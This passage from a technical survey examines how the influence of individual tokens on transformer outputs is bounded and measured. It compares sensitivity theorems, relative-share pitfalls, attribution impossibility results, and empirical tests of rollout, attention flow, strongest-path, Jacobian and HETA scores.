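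Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable in long strings. They add a small random change to all the parameters except the positional encodings and measure the mean squared change in the output over all strings. If the correct outputs are 1 and −1 and the model's vectors are long relative to its number of layers, this change is eventually at least about the average sensitivity divided by *n*. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, the same change as if the altered model had output 0 for every string. This holds however small the random change is, as long as the strings are long enough. For the first-bit task, average sensitivity divided by *n* tends to 0, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

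They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, repeating each setting ten times, and then added random noise to the parameters of the models that had learned the task. For parity, the resulting change in output grew steadily with string length. For majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits, the change was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When they followed training on 25-bit parity, the change caused by noise rose sharply just as the model solved the task.

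They also trained models on part of the data for random functions of ten bits, then used the models to predict the remaining outputs. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, which suggests that transformers tend to learn functions in which single tokens matter less.

Writing down intermediate results removes most of the difficulty. A model can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With this method, the models stayed robust to parameter noise even on strings of around 300 bits.

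The theorem has limits that matter for language models. It concerns very long strings and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the parameters that solve a task but not how training finds them.

Kövér and colleagues go further, also without a causal mask. With a positive ε and fixed parameters, they show that a transformer cannot compute any function with a fixed margin on sufficiently long strings, unless the function gives every string the same answer. This follows from the 1/n bound, since somewhere a single flipped bit must change the answer. (They call the size of a bit's replacement effect its "absolute influence", which is not the same quantity as δ.)

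With ε = 0, some parameters make the computation possible, but for certain functions they are extremely rare. If the parameters are random and the strings are long enough, there will almost certainly be some strings for which no single-bit flip changes the model's output. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the first-bit task, where flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Almost all parameter settings therefore fail on both tasks when the strings are long enough. Trained models still learned the first-bit task reliably at moderate lengths, so the failure may only appear on strings much longer than those used in practice.

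### Changing a small fraction of the tokens

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a related result for transformers with a causal mask. For any model and any tolerance for changes in its predicted probabilities, there is some fraction of the tokens that one can replace without exceeding that tolerance. The fraction is the same for texts of every length, and the replaced tokens may be anywhere except at the last position. The proof requires bounded positional encodings and continuous components, but no finite Lipschitz constant.

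Most positions in a long text have mostly unchanged tokens before them, so their attention averages barely change. A few early positions may change a great deal, but they make up a small part of what later positions average over. Pasten and colleagues show that if the representations of the original and changed texts are close at most positions and at the last one, the same is true in the next layer.

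One consequence involves two simple patterns, a string of zeros and the string 101001000…, in which the gaps between the ones keep growing. As the strings get longer, the fraction of positions at which they differ tends to zero. No single model of this type can therefore continue both correctly at every sufficiently long length while keeping a fixed margin between its first and second choices.

In one experiment, language models received a string of 190 zeros with some digits flipped at random. Flipping one digit never changed any model's predicted next token over 100 trials. This is weak evidence of harmful insensitivity, since 0 is still a sensible continuation. When flips did have an effect, digits near the end mattered most and early digits hardly mattered, which is the opposite of the order that path counts give.

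In a second experiment, Pasten and colleagues used a task in which one token should change the answer. They took 100 short Python functions, replaced one token in each to create a syntax error, and asked five models whether the code would compile. Most of the answers did not change. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 21% of cases, and Phi-4 in none. The models may be bad at checking syntax, so these failures do not establish that continuity is the cause. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were also more sensitive than smaller ones, so these results are a poor guide to today's leading models.

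Barbero and colleagues found a similar failure in a simpler task. They asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. At around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Adding a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, so the information about the zero was probably still available to the model in many of these cases.

The theorem does not give the size of the harmless fraction for any actual model. If that fraction is one in a million, the theorem permits a single token to have a large effect in any text shorter than a million tokens. Pasten and colleagues list ways to avoid the result, including scores that grow with the logarithm of the length and written reasoning whose length grows with the input.

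### Insertions and deletions

Many edits to a prompt add or remove tokens instead of replacing them. The lemma behind absolute influence does not cover these edits, because they change the number of sources in the dependency graph. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues compares texts position by position, so it does not cover them well either. Deleting the first letter of ABABAB… shifts every later letter by one place, so the new text differs from the old one at every position they share.

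Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In the example, the edit distance is 1. A Lipschitz bound in edit distance would limit how much the output can change per edit. The result by Barbero and colleagues covers only one such edit, repeating a text's last token.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) makes the much broader assumption that, for each transformer, there is a number *p* such that the model cannot distinguish two texts if at most *n/p* token duplications or deletions turn one into the other. The paper uses this assumption to derive an upper limit on the number of different token sequences the model can produce.

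The paper calls the assumption highly plausible but does not prove it. Retrieval from long documents sets a lower bound on *p*. Suppose a model can find a ten-token statement in a 10,000-token document and answer a question about it. Deleting the statement takes ten edits, or 0.1% of the length, and changes the answer. For that model, *p* must be greater than 1,000.

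## Relative influence: what dividing by the total hides

Relative influence shows how tokens compare but not how large their effects are. It also loses the guarantee behind absolute influence, because the lemma limits how far the output can move, not a token's share of the total. A token's share can rise or fall while its effect stays the same, and the shares add up to one even if the model's output never changes.

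### A ratio of two bounds

Suppose two tokens each have a bound of 10 on how far replacing them can move the output. Replacing the first moves it by 10, and replacing the second does not move it at all. Both bounds are correct, and dividing each by their total gives each token a relative influence of 1/2, even though only the first has any effect. Tokens with equal bounds can have true effects in any ratio.

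To put an upper limit on a token's share of the effects, we also need lower limits on the effects of the other tokens. If one token's effect is at most 2 and another's is at least 6, the first accounts for at most a quarter of their total. A measured replacement effect can supply the lower limit, but the smoothness constant cannot, because a step that ignores its argument also satisfies the condition on *c*.

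### Changing a share without changing an effect

If replacing three tokens one at a time moves an output by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.007, their shares of the total influence are 10%, 20% and 70%. Multiplying the read-out by 1,000 raises the effects to 1, 2 and 7 but leaves the shares unchanged. If the output is the difference between two logits, a change of 0.007 alters the odds between the two words by less than 1%, while a change of 7 multiplies them by about 1,100. Absolute influence also leaves out the read-out, but the bound accounts for it through the factor γ, which relative influence lacks.

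Filler has the opposite effect. Suppose a model adds up its tokens' contributions, and one token in a ten-token text has an absolute influence of 5 while the others have 1 each. That token's share is 5/14, or 36%. If we add 90 filler tokens with an absolute influence of 1 each, its share falls to 5/104, or 4.8%, although replacing it has the same effect as before. Yet the token looks more influential when we compare its share with an equal share, because it rises from 3.6 times an equal share to 4.8 times.

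In an attention model, adding filler tokens can reduce a token's actual effect as well as its share of the total influence, because the attention weights add up to one. But the share can also fall without any loss of actual effect.

The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, can change the ranking. Suppose replacing one word moves the output by 6 and replacing another moves it by 4, so their shares are 60% and 40%. If the tokeniser splits the first word into two pieces that contribute 3 each, the shares become 30%, 30% and 40%, and the second word is now the highest-ranked token. But replacing either piece might destroy the whole word, in which case each piece has an effect of 6 and the first word's combined share rises to 75%.

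### Shares of nothing and shares of combinations

Relative influence leaves out the read-out, so the shares stay the same even if we replace the read-out with one that returns 0 for every text, which means no token has any effect. Shares computed from derivatives have a milder version of this problem. When an output is saturated, two derivatives of 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹ become shares of 25% and 75%. Two tokens with large effects could have the same shares.

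Shares also make sense only if there is a total to divide. In the exclusive-or of two bits, each bit has a share of 1/2, but neither contributes half of the answer. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with attention flow. Two tokens can each send a flow of 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5. The flow is then 0.5 for each token alone and also 0.5 for both together, although the separate flows add up to 1.

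Metzger and colleagues avoid the conflict by defining the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their separate flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, which is a member's share under a standard method for dividing a team's earnings. They rightly call this correspondence trivial, because any list of token scores would be Shapley values if group values were defined the same way. Calling the flows Shapley values therefore adds no evidence that they describe what the model does.

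### Averaging over several inputs

An average profile can depend on whether we divide before or after averaging. In this example, two prompts have two tokens each:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, prompt A | 90 | 10 |
| Raw scores, prompt B | 1 | 9 |
| Average first, then divide | 83% | 17% |
| Divide first, then average | 50% | 50% |

Averaging first gives prompt A ten times the weight of prompt B, because A's scores add up to 100 and B's add up to 10. This order is suitable for measuring total sensitivity across a collection of texts. Dividing first gives every prompt the same weight and describes how influence is distributed within a typical prompt. But it also gives full weight to prompts in which no token has much influence. If prompt B's scores were 0.0001 and 0.0009, the last row would stay the same.

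Herasimchyk and colleagues average first, both for derivatives and for the blank-out test. Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues use both orders in *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning* (2025). They trained graph neural networks on the road maps of four cities to predict how far a junction is from the most distant point in its surroundings, which requires information from many steps away. To measure how far influence travels, they calculated the average distance at each junction, weighted by influence, and then averaged over junctions. Influence travelled 3.9 to 7.6 steps on the road maps, compared with 0.5 to 3.3 steps on three networks of scientific citations.

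To show how influence declines with distance, Liang and colleagues instead averaged the raw influence over all junctions and then divided by the average influence of a junction on itself. Influence faded more slowly on the road maps by this measure too, so their comparison between the two kinds of network does not depend on whether the averaging or the dividing comes first.

Dividing by the total is the right choice when the question is about distance. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a measure of range that adds up over interactions, so that it reflects their strength. Many short interactions can therefore increase the range. For instance, if we multiply each interaction's strength by its distance, ten interactions of strength 1 at distance 1 have the same total as one of strength 1 at distance 10. Dividing by the total strength gives average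 distances of 1 and 10. The paper therefore also defines normalised versions, which lose the information about strength.

### When a share above 1/L means something

The average share is 1/L, so at least one token must be above it unless all the shares are equal. Ram and colleagues read a share above 1/L as a sign of an outsized effect. By that test, if one token in a text of 100 has no path to the output and the others are alike, those 99 tokens each have a share of 1/99 and all count as outsized. The size of the excess matters, and it may be tiny. In the five-token graph at c = 1.01, tokens 3 and 4 have shares of 20.1%, compared with an equal share of 20%.

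Relative influence is most useful for comparing graph shapes at the same *c* and the same length. At c = 2, for example, the largest share in a long text is about 1/3 in a single chain but only 1/L in a balanced tree, so the worst-case bounds are very unequal across positions in the chain but not in the tree. The shares are exact for the additive model that attains the bound if all replacements move the embeddings by the same distance.

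A high maximum share is weaker evidence that a model has structure to exploit. In Ram and colleagues' approximation theorem, the upper limit on the error is proportional to δ/β, which is the total absolute influence. Suppose ten tokens have an absolute influence of 1 each, for a total of 10 and a maximum share of 10%. Raising one token's influence to 90 increases the maximum share to 91%, but it also increases the total to 99, so the limit on the error becomes almost ten times as large.

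The maximum share can also be high when no token is special. Consider a recurrent network that computes the parity of 20 bits. It combines the current parity *a* with the next bit *b* by computing

g(a, b) = 2 · |a − b| − 0.5, limited to the range 0 to 1

The limits push slightly wrong values back to exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up. The doubling gives a smoothness constant of 2, so the first bit has a share of 1/3 and the last has about a millionth. Yet flipping any bit changes the answer by exactly 1. An attention model without a causal mask can have the opposite problem, where all the bits have equal shares even though only the first one matters.

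### Correcting for position

In a model with a causal mask, early tokens have more paths, so a natural correction is to divide each token's score by the score its position alone would give it. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for how much of the text each position can attend to, but did not develop the correction.

Metzger and colleagues made the idea precise for attention flow. If every edge has the same capacity *c*, the corrected flow from every token should be *c*. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token *m* to the prediction of token *n* by

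1 + (O − (n − m)) − m

where O is the number of tokens the decoder handles. But *m* cancels out of this expression and leaves O − n + 1. With O = 10 and n = 8, the divisor is 3 for every token, so the correction has no effect on the ranking or the shares.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with equal capacities and at least two layers, the flow from position *s* to position *t* is c(t − s + 1). This gives a divisor that works. In the notation of Metzger and colleagues, it should be n − m, which is 7 for token 1 and 1 for token 7 in the same example.

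Even the right divisor does not isolate a token's influence on real attention. As Jin and colleagues point out, the flow from position *s* cannot exceed the combined weight of the last layer's edges into the answer position from *s* and all later positions. In one of their models, the flow was exactly equal to this limit. Dividing by t − s + 1 then gives the average weight of all those edges, as in this example with five positions:

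| Position | Last-layer weight | Flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Position 4 ties with position 3, although its own weight is only a sixth as large. The scores now rise towards the end of the text instead of falling as they did before.

For attention rollout, the corresponding divisor is the number of paths. In a model with 28 layers, Jin and colleagues count 28 paths from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. After division by these counts, the previous token would rank higher even if it had only 10⁻²⁵ of the rollout and the distant token had all the rest. The previous token's share is nearly always much larger than that, because with half the weight on the residual connection, a path with one attention edge contributes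 at least 4 × 10⁻⁹ times the attention weight on that edge. Dividing by the number of paths would therefore replace a strong preference for early tokens with an even stronger one for recent tokens.

An average profile measured on many texts would be a more realistic divisor, but dividing by it would also remove any real advantage a position has. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions of rollout and flow, so their experiments don't show whether a corrected version would predict replacement effects.

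### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what can be learned from scores that are complete and linear. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-zero input. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Two popular methods have both properties: SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a line from the baseline to the input.

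With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. For the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, the function min(10x, 5) gets a score of 5, although it is flat around x = 1. With the same input and baseline, |x − ½| gets a score of 0, although its slope at x = 1 is 1.

The general theorem covers many features. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. So in the worst case, a user who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether the output would rise or fall. The theorem assumes continuous features, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models that includes enough piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition.

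A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to predict whether the output would rise with a feature and whether it depended on the feature at all. Plain derivatives could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Once the question is specific, the researchers recommend changing the input and running the model many times.

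The theorem does not cover relative influence, whose shares add up to one whatever the output is. But part of the explanation still applies, because requiring scores to have a particular sum does not make them informative about what happens when an input changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain derivative reliably distinguishes features that matter from those that don't, if the changes are small enough. Their test compares the derivative with a threshold, which is impossible after dividing by the total because the derivative's size is lost. Two tokens with derivatives of 0.001 each have a share of 1/2, just as they would if both derivatives were 1,000.

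Users add up some kinds of token scores to predict an output. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a one-layer transformer without positional encodings cannot compute such a sum, apart from trivial cases. If a text repeats one token, attention averages identical vectors, so the output is the same for one copy as for ten, whereas a sum would grow with every copy.

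One proposed alternative gives each token two scores instead of a single share of the total. A token's value is its effect on its own, and its importance determines its weight in an average with the other tokens. Suppose "good" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0, and both have the same importance. The output for "good" is 2, and adding "the" lowers it to 1. A single share cannot show both that "the" has no effect of its own and that it halves the effect of "good".

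In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and complete (ranking every pair). If two features carry the same information, one trained model may rely more on the first and another more on the second. A faithful ranking would change with the model, so a stable one must either be wrong about one of the models or declare a tie. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models made the rankings stable but produced ties.

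The same argument applies to path counts. With a causal mask and at least two layers, they rank the tokens in the same strict order after every retraining, so they are stable and complete. Suppose a prompt states a fact twice, and one trained model relies on the first copy while another relies on the second. Path counts rank the first copy higher in both models, so they are wrong about one of them.

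## Tests against the measured effect of replacing tokens

An experimenter can check any token score by replacing tokens, rerunning the model, and comparing the measured effects with the score. Jin and colleagues did this with four language models and 576 prompts. Scores that add up all the paths did poorly, mainly because they ranked tokens by position. A score that uses only the strongest path from each token did much better, although nobody has proved why one path should be enough.

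### The strongest single path

Jin and colleagues use the same graph and edge strengths as attention rollout, with half the weight on the residual connection. They treat the strengths as electrical conductances, so the resistance of an edge is 1 divided by its strength, and the resistance of a path is the sum over its edges. A token's score is

score = 1 / (lowest resistance of any path from the token to the answer position)

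where the answer position is the last one in the prompt. They call this score RIFT. A single weak edge is enough to rule out a path, since an edge with a strength of 0.01 adds 100 to its resistance.

Finding the path of lowest resistance is a shortest-path problem, which a backward sweep through the layers solves exactly. At each layer, the sweep stores the lowest total resistance from each position to the answer. To compute the value for a position one layer down, it takes each edge leading up from that position, adds the edge's resistance to the value stored at its upper end, and keeps the smallest sum.

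In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and even attention, the last-layer edges into position 3 have strengths of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the stored resistances for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 6 and 1.5. In the first layer, the path from token 1 can stay at position 1, for a total resistance of 1 + 6 = 7, or move to position 2 (4 + 6 = 10) or position 3 (6 + 1.5 = 7.5), so the lowest resistance is 7. The same calculation gives 7.33 for token 2 and 3 for token 3, and the scores are 0.143, 0.136 and 0.333. Tokens 1 and 2 have almost equal scores, whereas rollout gives token 1 a third more than token 2 because token 1 has an additional path.

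Jin and colleagues compare this score with three that use all the paths: rollout, attention flow and effective resistance. Attention flow is the largest flow that the edges can carry from a token to the answer. Effective resistance is calculated by spreading a current over all the paths in the way that loses the least energy. Two separate paths with a resistance of 7 each have a combined effective resistance of 3.5, just as two parallel wires conduct better than one.

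The main theoretical result covers the case where every edge has the same strength *w*. Let *M* be the number of layers (at least two) and *n* the number of positions from the token to the answer, counting both ends.

| Score | Value when all edges are equally strong |
|---|---|
| Strongest path | w/M for every token |
| Attention flow | w · n |
| 1 / effective resistance | between w · n/M and w · n |
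| Attention rollout | w^M times the number of paths |

The first row holds because every path has M edges. For attention flow, *n* useful edges leave the token, so the flow cannot exceed w · n. The flow reaches this limit by following *n* routes that share no edges. Each route moves from the token to a different position, stays there through the middle layers, and moves to the answer in the last layer. Dividing a current equally among the same *n* routes gives the lower limit in the third row.

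All three scores that use every path therefore favour early tokens. Real edges are not equally strong, so the result shows only how these scores behave when attention carries no information about content.

### How the test worked

The test used three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and one Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Most prompts were synthetic retrieval tasks with a single letter as the answer. In the simplest task, the model looked up the letter paired with a key. In another, the key was paired with a word, and the word with the letter. In a third, each key appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to return the first. The remaining 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, each answered by a single word from the paragraph.

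Jin and colleagues chose 12 tokens to score in each prompt, including the ones that led to the answer, words from competing records or sentences, and filler. They replaced each token twice, each time with a different random token of the same kind. For the synthetic tasks, they recorded the change in the gap between the logits of the right answer and an unrelated letter. For SQuAD, they recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answer. They took the average size of the two changes as the measured effect. They then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and each score within each prompt, and averaged the correlations over prompts.

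They had expected effective resistance to work, but in an exploratory phase with other prompts, the strongest path did far better. They then fixed the code, the sample sizes and a rule for success before measuring any effects in the new prompts, which guards against choosing the winner after seeing the results. The strongest path had to beat rollout, attention flow and simple closeness to the answer in each of nine sets of 64 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval above zero every time.

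### Results

The strongest path outperformed the baselines in all 27 comparisons. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across the nine sets, and no baseline exceeded 0.37 on any set. The table combines the sets by task.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement between two replacements | Strongest path | Closeness to the answer | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
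| Look up a letter | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up in two steps | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Return the first of two letters | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The effects of two replacements of the same token had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, so 0.6 is high for this test. The strongest path predicted the effect of one replacement with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77–96% of the correlation between the two replacements.

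A token's closeness to the answer predicted its effect only in the two-step task, where filler came first and the relevant records came just before the question. In the other tasks, position was a poor predictor of effect, so a score that mainly reflects position was bound to fail.

Attention flow mainly reflected position. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, so one could predict its ranking without running the model. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between flow and closeness to the answer was −0.67 to −0.55, where −1 means that earlier tokens always rank higher. The correlation was −0.96 to −0.89 for effective resistance and −0.91 to −0.54 for rollout.

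Better edge strengths did not improve effective resistance. In the exploratory phase, Jin and colleagues also calculated the strengths from each layer's Jacobian, which accounts for everything the layer does to a small change in its input. They then set all the strengths to the same constant, and the ranking of the tokens hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.98).

Rollout's bias toward early tokens develops gradually as layers are added. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rollout gave higher scores to tokens close to the answer, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66.

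### What the strongest path detects

The strongest path for the token that holds the answer was direct in 94–100% of the prompts, meaning that it stayed at the token's own position for some layers, moved once to the answer position, and remained there. In the synthetic tasks, the move usually happened at the same layer in a given Qwen3 model, such as layer 20 of 28. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model reads the retrieved value at this layer, but they have not tested this by intervening there.

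Simpler scores for a single connection come close to the strongest path. The widest path, which scores a path by its weakest edge, tied with the strongest path in four of the nine sets and trailed it by no more than 0.06 in the others. The largest attention weight from the answer position to the token in any layer trailed it by 0.03 to 0.20. The results therefore support looking at one strong connection more than they support the resistance formula.

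Much of the strongest path's success comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. On the synthetic tasks, a score that marks only the tokens of the relevant records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the strongest path's, but it requires knowing the answer's location in advance. Among the other tokens, the correlation for the strongest path fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. These tokens had small effects, and even the effects of two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43. On SQuAD, the strongest path reached correlations of 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for marking the answer word and the words shared with the question, so there it captured more than the answer's location.

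There is no theoretical reason to expect a token's strongest path to be enough to measure its influence. If the attention weights were fixed and the layers only applied attention, the contributions of all the paths would add up, and rollout would be the right score. A token with 50 paths of weight 0.01 would then matter more than a token with one path of weight 0.1, but scoring by the strongest path would rank them the other way round. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that content travels through a few strong connections, which fits earlier findings that a small number of attention heads specialise in copying and retrieval. All their tasks involve retrieving something from the prompt, so the result could differ on a task where many tokens each contribute a little, such as judging the tone of a review.

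The experiment has other limits. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. The SQuAD results cover only questions that the models answered correctly, which were 72% of those tried for Qwen3 and 43% for Llama. Replacing one token at a time also misses facts that the prompt states twice. The tests included no version of rollout or flow that corrects for position.

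On the SQuAD prompts, scoring every token with the strongest path took about 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread once the model had run. Measuring the effect of replacing each token took 4.4 seconds per prompt for Qwen3 and 11.4 seconds for Llama, though running the replacements in batches would reduce this. However, the strongest-path method needs the attention weights of every layer, which the fast attention software in common use does not return.

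### Derivatives as predictors and as targets

Liu and colleagues tested derivative-based scores by deleting groups of tokens. Each of their three "Jacobian Scopes" measures how much the final representation moves along a different direction. The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a particular word, as described in the opening section. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself, because a longer vector scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident.

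The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole predicted distribution the most. The usual measure of such a change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero at the present input and cannot be negative, so its first derivative is zero as well. Its second derivative with respect to the final vector has a simple form,

F = Wᵀ · ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) · W

where *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The direction is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. The score thus uses second-order information about the prediction but still needs only one backward pass through the network.

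Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 story passages from the LAMBADA collection, whose last words are hard to guess without the full context, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. They deleted the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens and combined the drops in the correct word's log-probability into one number. The best Jacobian Scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other. The improvements were small compared with the gap between any of these methods and random deletion.

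The Fisher and Temperature Scopes do not use the correct word, yet they usually did at least as well as the scores that do. Liu and colleagues infer that the likely predictions depend on the same tokens that most affect the whole distribution.

The outcome depends heavily on what replaces a deleted token. Liu and colleagues first used a vector of zeros, then repeated the test with each model's padding token, a meaningless filler. The table gives the combined drop for two models on LAMBADA. A larger number means the method found more important tokens.

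| Model and substitute | Random tokens | Gradient times input | Best Jacobian Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, zeros | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, padding | 0.54 | 1.81 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-3 4B, zeros | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, padding | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In Gemma, the same tokens appear far less important when padding replaces them, with the advantage over random deletion shrinking from about 1.5 to 0.3. Neither substitute is a word that would plausibly appear in the text, so neither test measures quite the same thing as the replacements by Jin and colleagues.

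Finding an important group of tokens is also easier than ranking a dozen individual ones. Neither study tested the other's best method, so we do not know whether the Fisher Scope or the strongest path better predicts the effect of replacing tokens.

Jin and colleagues also tested how well each attention score predicted two derivative-based measures of sensitivity to very small changes. On the synthetic tasks, the strongest path was still the best predictor in six of seven sets for one measure and five of seven for the other. But rollout matched or beat it in two sets, one with the 1.7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and one with the 4-billion-parameter model. Rollout may do relatively better here because, like a derivative, it adds up contributions along all paths. A good match with derivatives is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts the effect of replacing a token.

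### Second derivatives and deletions

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to repair derivative-based scores by adding two other kinds of information. Their score for a token is

path weight × ( ½ · curvature + ½ · masking effect )

The path weight comes from attention rollout and the sizes of the value vectors. The curvature is the size of the second derivatives of the target word's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The masking effect is the change in the predicted distribution after hiding the token.

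The curvature term should help where the first derivative is zero but a larger change would still matter. It does not help with saturation in general. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of log(1 + eᶻ) with *z* far below zero, where the second derivative is also nearly zero. At z = −10, both derivatives are about 0.000045. Raising *z* to 10 changes the function by 10, while an estimate from the two derivatives gives 0.01. The masking term would detect such a change, because it is computed by running the model without the token.

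In their experiments, HETA did much better than nine other methods on two measures of how the predicted distribution shifts when one perturbs the input according to the scores. On the first measure, with GPT-J on a test of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3, integrated gradients 1.87 and rollout 0.41. Rollout was near the bottom on that test, but it came second when the model continued short biographies, scoring 1.91 to HETA's 3.80. Removing the path weight made HETA worse, so sums over paths can help when combined with other evidence.

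The size of HETA's advantage is hard to interpret because its score already includes the effect of hiding each token, which favors it in a test that perturbs tokens. Some of the published numbers also look wrong. In the results for Llama 3.1 70B, rollout has exactly the same score on the first measure, −1.48, for three different datasets. A third measure subtracts the share of influence on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. This difference cannot exceed 1 if no token has a negative score, but the published values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10.

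ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses only deletions. It removes many combinations of sentences from the context and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which sentences remain. Deleting combinations can reveal redundancy that single replacements miss. In the earlier example, a fact is stated twice and either copy is enough for an output of 1. If each copy is independently present in half the trials, the output averages 1 with a given copy and 0.5 without it, so the linear model gives each copy a weight of 0.5. The model is still an approximation, since it predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both copies are present.

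Pramanik and colleagues found that ContextCite scored well below HETA, but ContextCite was designed for whole sentences and they tested it on individual tokens. Jin and colleagues left ContextCite and a 2025 successor, which also learns from deletions, out of their comparison because these methods need many extra runs or additional training. The strongest path has therefore not been tested directly against either method.

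### Average profiles and rankings within a prompt

The failure of rollout in these tests may seem to conflict with its close match to the average influence profiles that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured. But the studies asked different questions. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how much influence each position has on average over many texts, and they state that attribution for particular inputs was not their aim. Jin and colleagues predicted which tokens matter most within one prompt. A score can be perfect at the first task and useless at the second, as in this example with two prompts:

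| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effects, prompt A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Measured effects, prompt B | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Average, and predicted profile | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The prediction equals the average exactly. Its rank correlation with the effects is 0.5 in prompt A and −0.5 in prompt B, so the mean correlation is 0.

For the ALiBi models, the rollout of Herasimchyk and colleagues does not depend on the prompt's content. It gives the same profile for every prompt of a given length, so it cannot distinguish a fact from filler at the same position.

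The studies also used different versions of rollout. Jin and colleagues used the half-weight version, which also fails on average profiles. Neither study tested whether measured mixing weights would also improve the ranking of tokens within a prompt.

Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a correction of this kind in *Pay Attention to What Matters*. They found that in Mistral-7B, the vector on the residual connection was typically about 100 times as long as the attention output added to it. They replaced the fixed weight of one half with weights proportional to these lengths, the simpler formula that Herasimchyk and colleagues later compared with their own. They tested the correction by placing an instruction, such as to summarise a text in French, at the start of prompts of different lengths. The instruction's rollout score rose with prompt length, although the model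 became less likely to follow the instruction. The corrected score correlated positively with the model's chance of following it.

With such a strong residual connection, the sum over paths depends much less on the number of paths. If attention has a weight of about 0.01 in each of Mistral's 32 layers, paths that use attention in only one layer carry about 85% of the weight of all paths that use attention. The sum is then close to the total of the direct attention weights from the answer position to the token. Jin and colleagues tested the average of these direct weights over all layers, and it did significantly worse than the strongest path in eight of nine sets. Realistic mixing weights would probably remove much of rollout's bias toward early tokens, but they might not make it perform as well as the strongest path.

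### Cutting the connections

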